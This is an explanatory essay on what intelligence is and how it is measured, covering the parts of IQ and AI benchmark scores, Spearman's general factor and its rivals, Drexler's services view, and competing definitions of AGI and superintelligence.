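# What Intelligence Is and How to Measure It Beyond the Human Level

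## The parts of an intelligence measurement

An intelligence measurement is a number given to a person, an animal or a machine based on how well it does mental tasks. The best known is the intelligence quotient, or IQ. Psychologists devised the first IQ tests in the early twentieth century to find schoolchildren with intellectual disabilities, and armies, employers and clinics later adopted them for other purposes. AI companies and independent testers now publish similar numbers for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Scores for people and machines have the same five parts, which are easiest to see in an example.

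The test publisher Pearson sells a standard IQ test for adults, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, now in its fifth edition (WAIS-5). Pearson's *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale-Fifth Edition Score Report* (2024), a sample for prospective users, gives an invented 70-year-old woman a Full Scale IQ of 111, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 106 to 116. Her score is at the 77th percentile for her age. OpenEd MB's *Standardization and the Intelligence Quotient* explains that the scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of about 15, so about 2 percent of people score above 130.

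The *bearer* of a score is whatever people attribute the score to. Here it is one woman, working alone on one day, without a dictionary or a calculator. Testers set that boundary by convention. If she could consult her daughter, the score of 111 would describe the pair.

The *task set* is the collection of problems on which she works. WAIS-5 has 20 subtests, and the Full Scale IQ draws on seven. In these the woman finds what two words have in common, defines words, copies patterns with coloured blocks, completes visual matrices, balances pictured scales, puts spoken digits in order and copies symbols against the clock. The previous edition used ten subtests for the same score. In Pearson's *Test framework, revision goals, and general practice issues* the company gives its reasons for the change. The seven predict school achievement and other outcomes better, and they relate more closely to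 g, the statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. The seven-subtest version also did most to minimise racial and ethnic differences in the result, which is a consideration of fairness and comes from no theory of the mind. Other selections from the same sitting give the same woman other numbers: 115 if the scorer leaves out working memory and speed, 101 on the nonverbal composite. (When the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence in 1923 as what the tests test, he left it to test makers to say which of these was hers.)

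The *weighting* determines how much each task counts. A scorer converts the raw result of each of the seven subtests to a scaled score, on which 10 is average, and adds up the scores. The woman's total is 14 + 15 + 11 + 12 + 10 + 9 + 11 = 82, which a table converts to an IQ of 111. Every subtest counts equally, so Pearson set the weight of each ability by choosing how many subtests measure it. Verbal comprehension and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) have two each, while visual-spatial skill, working memory and processing speed have one each. Pearson considered using two from each of the five domains but decided that this would give too little weight to learned knowledge and fluid reasoning. It also argues that language plays a larger part in people's everyday dealings than the other domains do.

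The next part is the *grader*, which decides whether a response was good. It can be a person, an answer key, a program or an event. An examiner can grade a block pattern by checking whether it matches the picture, but has to grade a definition of a word by comparing it with sample answers in a manual. For the verbal subtests, Pearson reports how far different scorers agree. In the new edition, Pearson kept the questions in one of these subtests, Comprehension, but revised the scoring criteria and updated the sample answers "to account for societal and language changes". The same reply could therefore earn different marks in the two editions.

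A score gets its meaning from comparison with the performance of a *reference group*. For WAIS-5 this is a sample of 2,020 people, according to Pearson's *WAIS-5 “By the numbers”* (2025), and the scorer compares each examinee with people of about the same age. The same performance can earn quite different scores when compared with different age groups. The woman's 31 raw points for block patterns earn her an 11 among people her age, a little above average, but only an 8 among people aged 20 to 34. Her vocabulary score instead rises from 15 among people her age to 16 in the younger group.

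### The same parts in a score for a machine

On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that independently tests AI models, announced that Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 66 on the firm's Intelligence Index, the highest score it had measured. On a later version of the index, the same model at the same setting scores 53.

The score fell because the firm changed the task set and the weighting, not because the model got worse. Much of the fall comes from a single component, a test of work through a computer's command line. Fable 5.1 scored 91.4 percent on the old edition of this test and 52.0 percent on its harder successor. The test's weight also fell, from 16 percent of the index in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026) to 10 percent in the later version. At the June weight, the old edition would have contributed about 14.6 of the 66 points, compared with 5.2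 of the 53 for its successor.

The index has since changed again. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Equal weighting is still the firm's choice, as were the weights of 30, 20, 30 and 20 percent it gave the somewhat different categories of the earlier version.

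The bearer's boundaries are harder to define for a machine than for a person. Fable 5.1 has five effort settings, which control how much text it produces while working toward an answer, and its score ranged from 58 to 66 across them. During the September test, Anthropic's servers also passed requests that had set off a safety filter to one of two older models, which wrote about 4 percent of the output. Strictly, then, the 66 belongs to Fable 5.1 at its highest setting, with older models occasionally answering in its place. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also labels one exam "with tools" and a chart-reading test "no tools" in its table of results, since a model that can run programs or look things up is in effect a different bearer.

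The index uses several kinds of grader. For coding tasks, a suite of tests runs the model's program and passes or fails it. For many office tasks, the graders are language models, which mark an answer against a list of criteria or choose the better of two answers. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to newer grader models in August, the same models' scores rose slightly, which the firm attributed to more robust grading.

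Part of the index has no human reference group. One of its evaluations, AA-Briefcase, tests models on business projects that span several weeks. The results are Elo ratings, which come from chess and derive each player's strength from wins and losses against the others. Such ratings need a fixed point, so the firm assigned 1000 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its medium setting.

### Benchmarks, AGI and superintelligence

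A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The Intelligence Index combines nine of them. When the best models all do very well on a benchmark, it can no longer tell them apart. Psychologists call this loss of information a ceiling effect, and Artificial Analysis dropped one benchmark in June because of it. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, describes evaluations generally as "being outpaced by the progress they were built to measure".

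*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI at roughly human level on most cognitive tasks. The five parts help to show where definitions differ. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The tasks in this definition are paid work, and a system must do better than people, not just as well. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets the level at the median human on most cognitive tasks, paid or not, so its reference group is individual people today. Neither definition weights the tasks. Both say "most", which leaves open whether a system that fails at a few very important tasks would qualify.

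*Superintelligence* is the level above. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its usual meaning, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

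Good compares machines with the cleverest individual. Genewein and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and should need no more than about a tenth of the time. They allow these imaginary experts only the technology of 2010. Without some such limit, the experts could in principle build a superintelligence and give it the problem, and no machine could ever count as better than people.

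Good, Bostrom and the DeepMind group disagree about which humans a machine has to beat. They all assume that the comparison is with humans, and Genewein and colleagues say explicitly that their definitions are relative to human performance.

### Three forms of anthropocentrism

To be *anthropocentric* is to take human abilities, interests or judgement as the standard. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) criticise definitions of AGI in terms of people as anthropocentric. They point out that apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling, and ask why apes shouldn't be the standard. Every intelligent creature finds some tasks easy and others nearly impossible. A human standard emphasises what humans do well, such as learning languages, and plays down what they do badly, such as holding many things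 in mind at once.

The charge has some force, but the word covers three different practices, and a measure may involve one without the others.

**Humans choose the tasks.** People fill tests with tasks they find interesting, useful or at least possible. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention some tasks that people are hopeless at, such as detecting electrical fields in water and calculating a hundred digits of pi in one's head. No IQ test has a subtest for either. Such a subtest would be of little use, because IQ tests are meant to tell people apart and nearly everybody would score zero.

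**Humans judge the answers.** The examiner with the manual is the simplest case. Often the human judgement is less direct. In GDP.pdf, one of the nine evaluations in the Intelligence Index, models answer questions about long professional documents, and another language model marks the answers against 1,275 criteria that experts wrote (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A good answer that none of those experts had thought of might earn no marks.

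**Scores are relative to humans.** An IQ is only a position among people. Some scores for machines work in a similar way. In June, Artificial Analysis reset the scale of GDPval-AA, another of its tests of professional work, so that 1000 stands for human performance. The leading model then had a score of 1818, with language models as the judges.

In AutomationBench-AA, people supply some of the three parts but not others. It consists of 657 office tasks in simulated business software. People devised the tasks and specified what should be true at the end of each. A program then checks the final state of the software and gives credit for the share of objectives the model met, or no credit if the model broke a rule. The result is a percentage of objectives, which doesn't depend on how well humans do the same tasks. A tournament between chess programs depends even less on people. They choose chess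 as the skill to measure, but the rules determine who wins and the ratings come from games against other programs.

The reverse combination also exists, at least in theory. Genewein and colleagues use as background a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle pose, giving simpler tasks more weight. Nobody picks the tasks one by one, and nobody grades the answers, because each task has its own rule for assigning reward. But Genewein and colleagues still take their reference points from people when they describe how far along this scale AGI and superintelligence lie.

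An objection to one form may not apply to the others. A percentile among 70-year-olds tells us almost nothing about a language model. But an answer to a multiplication problem with two large numbers is right or wrong no matter who works it out, even though a person came up with the problem.

### When the candidate is better than the examiner

Every part of WAIS-5 depends on people who can do its tasks. Its authors knew the solutions to their puzzles, its examiners can tell a good definition from a poor one, and its sample of 2,020 includes people who did better and worse than the woman who scored 111. People who write tests for AI are losing this advantage in some subjects. Genewein and colleagues list, among the recent work of AI systems, a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time under an outside force. The proof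 settled a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so few people who write mathematics exams could have supplied a model answer.

We need to know which parts of a measurement still work when the system being tested is better at the tasks than the people who built the test. Here, a part works if it helps the score distinguish better systems from worse ones by the ability the testers set out to measure.

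## Intelligence as a property, a hidden cause or a being

The ability that testers try to measure is usually called intelligence, a word people use for three different things. Someone who says that crows are more intelligent than pigeons is talking about a property that both have to some degree. A teacher who says that a girl does well in every subject because of her intelligence is talking about a cause inside the girl. "A superintelligence" is a being that thinks and perhaps has plans. A test score is direct evidence only about the property, so inferring a cause or a being from it takes further argument.

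Intelligence as a property is how well a system performs, whatever goes on inside it. Performance is always at particular tasks, so a general measure requires choosing a set of tasks and deciding how much each one counts. The English psychologist Charles Spearman thought this was hopeless. In *The Abilities of Man* (1927) he imagined an "S.Q." for sport, modelled on IQ. A boy who is school champion at running and jumping may be very bad at cricket, shooting or mountaineering, and nobody can say whether cricket, tennis and billiards should count as one ability or as many. If IQ tests only averaged abilities, they would have the same problem. Spearman believed that they worked for another reason, which he had found more than twenty years earlier.

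### Spearman's general factor

For *General Intelligence* (1904), Spearman compared boys' examination results at a preparatory school with their musical talent and their ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. For each pair of measures he calculated a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of results agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. All the correlations were positive.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
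|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The numbers also fall in a regular way, with one exception, as one reads down a column or along a row. Spearman explained both facts by dividing every result into two parts. One part reflects a general factor, *g*, which differs from boy to boy but is the same for any one boy in all his subjects. The other part is specific to the subject. In a notation close to his later one, the result of boy *x* in subject *a* is

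result = (loading of *a* on *g*) × *g* of *x* + (weight of the specific part) × *s* of *x* in *a*

A subject's loading is its correlation with *g*. If the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to each other, the correlation between two subjects is the product of their loadings.

Anyone can check this against the table. Classics, French, English and mathematics can form two pairs in three ways, and the product of the two pairs' correlations should be the same each time. The products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, so one factor fits these four subjects fairly well but not exactly. The same rule gives the loadings. The square of the loading for classics should equal its correlation with French times its correlation with English, divided by the correlation between French and English: 0.83 × 0.78 / 0.67 = 0.97, which makes the loading 0.98. Using mathematics and music instead gives a loading of 0.93.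 Factor analysis, the general method that grew out of this work, finds the loadings that best reproduce the whole table. These are about 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music. The product of the loadings for French and mathematics is 0.66, and their correlation in the table is 0.67.

The American psychologist Arthur Jensen became the best-known defender of *g* later in the century. In *The g Factor* (1998), he describes how to calculate a person's *g* score by multiplying their standardised score on each test by the test's loading and adding up the results. The total only estimates *g*, because every test also measures something else.

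The procedure depends on differences among the people tested. If all the boys had had the same amount of *g*, it would have produced no correlations, and the analysis would have found no general factor, however clever they were. A single machine tested by itself therefore has no *g* in this sense.

Spearman was at first careful not to treat what he had found as a thing. In 1904 he wrote of a common "Function (or group of Functions)" and called "thingness" a crutch for popular thought that had no place in strict science. In 1927 he still insisted that *g* was a magnitude, not a concrete thing. He explained that he had defined it by where to find it, much as a gambler can bet on a face-down card by putting money on it.

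But Spearman also suggested that *g* might be the amount of a general "mental energy", which drove many specific "engines" in different parts of the nervous system. He cited experiments in which people pulled against a weight, and their pulls weakened by about a fifth while they did sums. He took this as a sign that both activities drew on one supply. However, competition between two activities in one person does little to explain why some people do better than others at nearly everything. Jensen regards the energy as a metaphor, since Spearman never proposed a mechanism and only hoped that physiologists would one day find one.

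### The same pattern without a general factor

In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), the educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to produce such a table another way. Suppose you throw a handful of dice and note the total, then rethrow half of them and note the new total for the whole handful. Over many repetitions the two totals correlate at 0.5, because they share half their dice. In general, the correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the numbers of dice in the two totals.

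Thomson designed ten imaginary tests around a pool of 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each. The other 36 counted towards several, usually two, three or four, and none counted towards more than five, so nothing in the design resembled a general factor. Two of the tests, for instance, had 20 and 21 dice with five in common, so their expected correlation was 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

Thomson and his students threw the 145 dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and treated the totals as marks. At that time, Spearman judged a table by how closely its columns rose and fell together, and took a value near 1 as proof of a general factor. The table made from the dice scored 1.04. An experimenter would have needed more than a thousand subjects to tell it from a similar table that did contain a general factor. Spearman complained that Thomson had arranged the dice beforehand.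 Thomson agreed that the arrangement wasn't random, but pointed out that Spearman's test would accept it and many others. He also warned against concluding that general ability was a fiction, since the mathematics didn't settle the question.

In later versions of Thomson's theory, the mind has a large pool of elementary "bonds", and each test draws on a random share of them, so tests overlap by chance. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, works out the expected correlation between two tests as the square root of the product of their shares. If one test draws on 64 percent of the bonds and another on 36 percent, the correlation is √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48. Two tests with *g* loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 also correlate at 0.48, so we can't tell from correlations alone which account is right. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that, on Thomson's account, the positive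 correlations would disappear if psychologists could build tests that each measured only one thing, but such tests appear to be impossible to make.

Tredoux thinks the agreement between the two formulas favours Spearman. If any bond can help with any test, he argues, each bond is a small piece of general ability, and Thomson has only divided *g* into parts. He also doubts that independent bonds could solve a problem with many interdependent steps, since something has to divide up the work and combine the results. His first argument is a good one against the later theory, but not against the dice of 1916, none of which helped with more than half the tests. The pool Thomson described, made up of inherited genes, bits of knowledge, practised skills and "little habits of thought", is also a very different kind of cause from a single energy.

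In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities correlate because they help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow a mathematics lesson more easily, and a child who reasons well can more easily guess what a new word means. The authors called this mutualism, the ecologists' term for species that benefit one another. In their model each ability *x<sub>i</sub>* grows as follows:

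d*x<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = *a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *x<sub>i</sub>*/*K<sub>i</sub>*) + *a<sub>i</sub>* Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*/*K<sub>i</sub>*

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the speed of growth, *K<sub>i</sub>* the limit the ability would reach on its own, and *M<sub>ij</sub>* the help it gets from ability *j*. Growth stops when *x<sub>i</sub>* equals *K<sub>i</sub>* plus the sum of the other abilities, each multiplied by its *M<sub>ij</sub>*. If two abilities have limits that are unrelated but vary equally from person to person, and each helps the other with a strength of 0.2, their final levels correlate at about 0.38, although no child started with a general factor. Unlike the dice, the model also implies that an improvement in one ability should spread to others over time.

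Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in their *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*, write that the basic idea of *g* theory went "unchallenged for almost a century" before such network models. Thomson had in fact challenged it, but with little effect.

### The charge of reification

To reify is to treat an abstraction or a statistical summary as if it were a concrete thing. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused believers in *g* of this in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He wrote that the first component the analysis extracts is a "mathematical abstraction" and "not a 'thing' with physical reality" (SuperSummary's study guide to the book quotes both phrases).

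In Gould's technical argument, each test is an arrow, and the arrows of highly correlated tests point in nearly the same direction. Spearman's *g* is an axis through the middle of the bundle. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone instead placed several axes near separate clusters of arrows, for verbal, mathematical, spatial and other abilities, and the general factor vanished even though the correlations were the same. Gould concluded that *g* could have no inherent reality if its appearance depended on the analyst's choice of axes.

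A general factor still appears after the rotation, but one level up. Axes that follow the clusters closely aren't at right angles, so the separate abilities still correlate with one another. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* describes this hierarchy, with specific tests at the bottom, broad abilities above them and *g* at the top. Most researchers accept it as a description, but they still dispute what *g* means. Mental speed is one of the proposed explanations that have replaced mental energy.

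Others gave Gould's warning before he did. *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (Thomson, 1951) has a section on the danger of "reifying" factors, and Spearman made much the same point in his remark about the card.

Much of the case for *g* rests on its regularity. Jensen reports that across the widest variety of mental tests, loadings on *g* are always positive and range continuously from just above zero to just below one. Their order also makes psychological sense, since loadings are high for tests of grasping relations and inferring rules and low for tests of speed at simple, repetitive tasks. In Spearman's analyses of about 100 tests for schoolchildren, the loadings were 0.94 for matrix puzzles, 0.87 for completing a series, 0.24 for tapping speed and 0.04 for running a pencil maze quickly. Defenders also cite evidence from outside the tests. According to *Individual Differences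 in Attention and Intelligence*, *g* predicts academic achievement, job performance, income and health, and Tredoux gives the correlation between intelligence and brain size in adults as about 0.4.

This kind of evidence is good evidence that *g* isn't an arbitrary number, but it isn't evidence for a single cause. If Thomson's theory of bonds were right, *g* would still predict success at school and work, because schools and jobs would draw on the same pool of bonds as the tests, and a bigger brain might hold more of them. Psychologists therefore ask whether *g* is a cause of people's performance on tests or a consequence of it. If it is a consequence, it can still be a useful summary, but nobody can raise it directly and expect every score to rise. AI models' scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, and that pattern has the same range of possible explanations.

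### A being or a pool of services

The hidden cause Spearman proposed, if it exists, is a quantity in a person. The engineer Eric Drexler attributes the different idea of an intelligence as a being to our habit of thinking about machines as if they were human. In the essay *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* he describes intelligence as a capacity and "a resource for solving problems". One AI system does mathematics, another designs proteins, and models can pass tasks to other models. Developers can copy each system and run it millions of times. Drexler is willing to call all this intelligence, but he sees no entity in it that one could sensibly call "the AI".

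Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, had worked out the idea at length under the name Comprehensive AI Services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task with bounded resources in bounded time. Superhuman translation would be a service, even though it requires detailed knowledge of history, engineering and science. Drexler counts the development of new services as a service too. The system as a whole could then acquire any abilities people wanted, and get better at acquiring new ones, without containing an agent that rewrites itself in pursuit of its own goals. He considers such agents products that the system can make, but unnecessary for progress.

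The argument depends on separating learning from competence. Drexler points out that people call children intelligent because of what they can learn and adults because of what they can do. The two usually go together in humans, though an expert with severe amnesia may keep great skill and learn nothing new. In AI, the two are routinely separate. Developers train a model, test it and then release it, and the released model no longer changes as it did during training. It can pick up a rule from examples in a conversation, but it will lose the rule by the next one unless someone has saved it. If a new version can handle a subject that the old one could not, most of the learning took place in the company's development process, which drew on its data, its staff and perhaps the older model as an assistant.

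One reply to Drexler is that agents are useful, so people will build them whether or not they are necessary. A company may get all it needs from a catalogue of services, but an owner who just wants more money may prefer a system that he can tell to earn some with hardly any supervision. In his essay, Drexler grants that powerful agents are possible and would pose security challenges, but he calls their added value "surprisingly small" because other ways of organising AI are equally capable and easier to manage.

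This estimate has held up poorly. In 2026 developers run language models as agents, alone and in teams, and testers now evaluate them in that role. Artificial Analysis, for example, scores models on business projects and office tasks that require a system to decide its own next step. Agents have turned out to be an ordinary way to sell the services that Drexler had in mind.

Critics also reply that a pool of services can behave as a single agent. Drexler denies that the two are equivalent. He argues that a system made of rational agents need not pursue any overall goal, and that systems of many agents differ in structure from single agents. But he also says that the conditions for avoiding "emergent agent-like behaviors" need further study.

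The agent teams lend some support to both sides. In a typical team, one copy of a model divides up the work, other copies do the pieces, and further copies check the results. The team resembles a pool of resources in that somebody assembles it for one job, its members are interchangeable, and it may cease to exist when the job is over. But during the job it pursues a goal, detects failures and reassigns work, so it makes sense to predict its behaviour by treating it as one agent, as we do with a company or an army. Whether a pool of AI systems forms one agent therefore depends on how people organise it, and the same models may form part of an agent at one time and a set of separate tools at another.

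The philosopher David Pearce takes almost the opposite view to Drexler and holds that full intelligence needs a unified self. Different parts of your brain process the colour, shape and motion of a passing car, yet you experience one car, in one scene, from one point of view. Philosophers call this phenomenal binding. Pearce points to patients who have partly lost it through brain damage. Some can see only one object at a time and others can't see motion, and they have great trouble with tasks most people find trivial. He infers that binding gives the brain much of its power. He also believes that digital computers can't do this, and that therefore no program, or team of thousands of programs, could be a subject of experience or have what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence.

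The patients' cases show that human brains need to combine information and that people suffer when this fails, but not that a unified experience is the only way to combine it. A driving program can track a car's position, shape and speed in one record, whether or not it experiences anything. If binding were essential to competence, there should be tasks at which digital systems keep failing because they lack it, and Pearce's argument would be much stronger if he could name one that could be used as a test. He could answer that the missing ability is knowing what experiences are like. The dispute would then be about consciousness, and we couldn't settle it with a problem-solving score.

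### Who or what earned the score

A team of agents' score has to be assigned to some system, whether or not the team counts as a being. The score can change enormously depending on what the tester counts as part of that system, even if the model stays the same.

Tools are the simplest case. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers without tools tests how well a model can carry out a long procedure. With a calculator, the same problem tests whether the model can recognise a multiplication and copy the numbers correctly. Both abilities are worth knowing about, but if a tester reports only the model's accuracy, readers can't tell which one was tested.

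Copies can make an even bigger difference. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 2 percent of its attempts. If 100 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or 87 percent. That helps only if something can pick out the correct solution, such as a program that checks proofs. The 87 percent success rate then belongs to the 100 copies and the checker together.

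Without a checker, the copies might vote. On a question with two possible answers, if each copy is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 101 independent copies will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time. Real copies are never quite independent, because they have had the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, like two of Thomson's tests that share most of their dice. Each additional copy therefore adds less than these figures suggest.

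A human partner can raise or lower a model's score. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly on its own, and a doctor overrules ten of its answers. If seven of those ten were right and the doctor gets only four of the ten right, the pair scores 87. A doctor who knew when to distrust the model would raise the score above 90. Each score is a property of the pair, and the same model could score differently with another doctor.

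The right boundary depends on the purpose of the measurement. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI system needs the score of a doctor and the system working together. A researcher checking whether a new training method worked should test the model alone, with the same effort setting and tools as its predecessor. For comparisons with large groups of human experts, such as Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, the natural choice is to test a team of agents with its tools. A fair report would state how many copies the team used, how long they ran and what help they got from people.

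## What competing definitions count as intelligence

Two people can agree on a system's score and still disagree about whether it measures intelligence. Depending on the definition, a seven-year-old who picks up any new game in minutes but knows very little could be more or less intelligent than a surgeon who operates superbly but, since an illness, can't learn anything new.

Experiments can't show that a definition is false, so we need another way to choose between definitions. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows one from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who studied how scientists replace everyday concepts with more exact ones. For example, the everyday word "fish" once covered whales and seals, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that was more useful to them. Carnap thought the new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace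 it in most cases, exactly worded, fruitful in helping scientists state general laws, and simple, though simplicity matters least. Defining intelligence as speed over 100 metres would be exact and simple, but too far from the everyday concept to replace it.

### Definitions based on human tests

The narrowest definition comes from Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923). Boring observed that people's scores on an intelligence test differ widely, hardly change when they retake it, and put them in roughly the same order as other such tests do. He proposed that psychologists call the measurable capacity behind this pattern intelligence, and claim nothing more until new observations allowed them to extend the definition.

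Boring compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. He compared a special ability, such as arithmetic, to a machine that uses the power for one purpose. Some competent surgeons in the American army scored low on its tests, and he saw no contradiction in this. They had the necessary knowledge and skill, but had probably acquired them relatively late.

He was stricter about animals. An animal that learns a maze shows some special ability, but psychologists can't call the maze an intelligence test until they find that success in it correlates with the common factor behind the other tests. The same condition should apply to machines. If a language model scores 130 on an IQ test, we know how it did on the questions, but psychologists learned what such a score implies about other abilities by studying people. Chen adds that developers could raise a system's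 score by training it for each subtest separately, without making it any better at other things.

A second group of definitions replaces the single score with a profile of human abilities. Most draw on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a detailed version of the hierarchy of abilities under *g*. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this theory, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses it to define AGI as AI that can at least match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and tests ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total.

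| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

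These scores no longer describe the best models, but in August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave none for newer ones. The zeros for memory storage show why the profile matters, because a system could score 90 percent in total and still have what they call "amnesia", starting every conversation from scratch. Developers partly make up for this by letting a model read very long texts at once, such as all the code of a program. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this a workaround that would fail on tasks requiring weeks of accumulated experience.

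*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also lists ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, it proposes reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms in a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. It doesn't propose a total score.

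The two lists differ in ways that affect the result. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of the score. Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they would still measure it. Metacognition is a separate faculty on only one of the lists. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts a century of test construction and a clearly specified reference group as strengths of this type of definition. It also points out that a theory of human abilities doesn't determine how to adapt the tests for machines, how to weight them or where to set the pass mark, so whoever makes these choices should disclose them.

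### Goals, learning and adaptation

According to Chen, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 definitions before writing their own. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...", and later expressed this as a formula. Unlike the human profiles, their verbal definition names no human ability and allows a system to reach its goals by any method.

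A definition that judges by success can count luck as intelligence. Chen illustrates this with the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could have more sweets if they waited. A child who ends up with more may have foreseen the benefit or may have got there by accident. Chen raises this objection to definitions based on reward, but it also applies to those based on goals. Requiring success in "a wide range of environments" partly answers it, since an agent is unlikely to be lucky in all of them.

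François Chollet (2019), a software engineer and AI researcher, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. He objects to measuring skill itself because developers can give a system so much built-in knowledge or training data that it becomes good at nearly any chosen task. ARC Prize, the organisation behind his benchmark, calls this "buying" skill. Chollet's measure therefore takes into account what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much experience it needed, and how different the new tasks were from that experience. If two systems become equally good at a puzzle, one after ten examples and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent, other things being equal. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes him as calling intelligence a process and skill the output of that process.

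François Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles in which the test-taker has to work out a rule from a few demonstrations. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency, measured by the cost of running them. But a system can be cheap to run because its developers paid for a great deal of training beforehand, and under Chollet's definition that training would count against it.

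Chen makes three objections to Chollet's definition. One, that it assumes unlimited data and computing power, is mistaken, because Chollet counts experience against a system so that unlimited data can't hide the difference between systems. Chen also cites evidence that children learn better than adults, which would mean that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chollet's supporters can reply that adults know more and that knowledge isn't what he set out to measure. The third objection, that ranking learners by efficiency can require picking a level of skill first, is harder to answer. Suppose Anna needs 10 hours to get 90 percent of a subject right and 40 hours to reach 95 percent, while Ben needs 15 hours and 20 hours. Anna is more efficient if the goal is 90 percent, but Ben is more efficient if it is 95 percent.

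The AI researcher Pei Wang also cares more about how a system copes than about what it can already do. He considers an information-processing system intelligent if it adapts to its surroundings "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources" (quoted by Chen). A system with every answer and unlimited time wouldn't need intelligence. Wang requires a system to make the best use of what it has, even if it doesn't succeed. In a 2018 survey of researchers and engineers, 56 percent agreed with this definition, more than with any of the eight others.

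Chen objects that definitions based on adaptation count too many things as intelligent. Viruses can infect several species, and tardigrades, animals less than a millimetre long, survive freezing. Wang's wording excludes some of these cases, since having a tough body doesn't involve processing information. Bacteria are harder to exclude because they sense their surroundings and respond.

### Prediction, benefit and concept fidelity

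Some researchers think that prediction underlies all these abilities. Suppose you expect a walk to school to take 30 minutes, notice after 20 that you are only halfway, and start to run. You made a prediction, found an error and corrected it. On this view, people learn and solve problems in much the same way. Prediction is relatively easy to test, because we can compare predictions with what happens.

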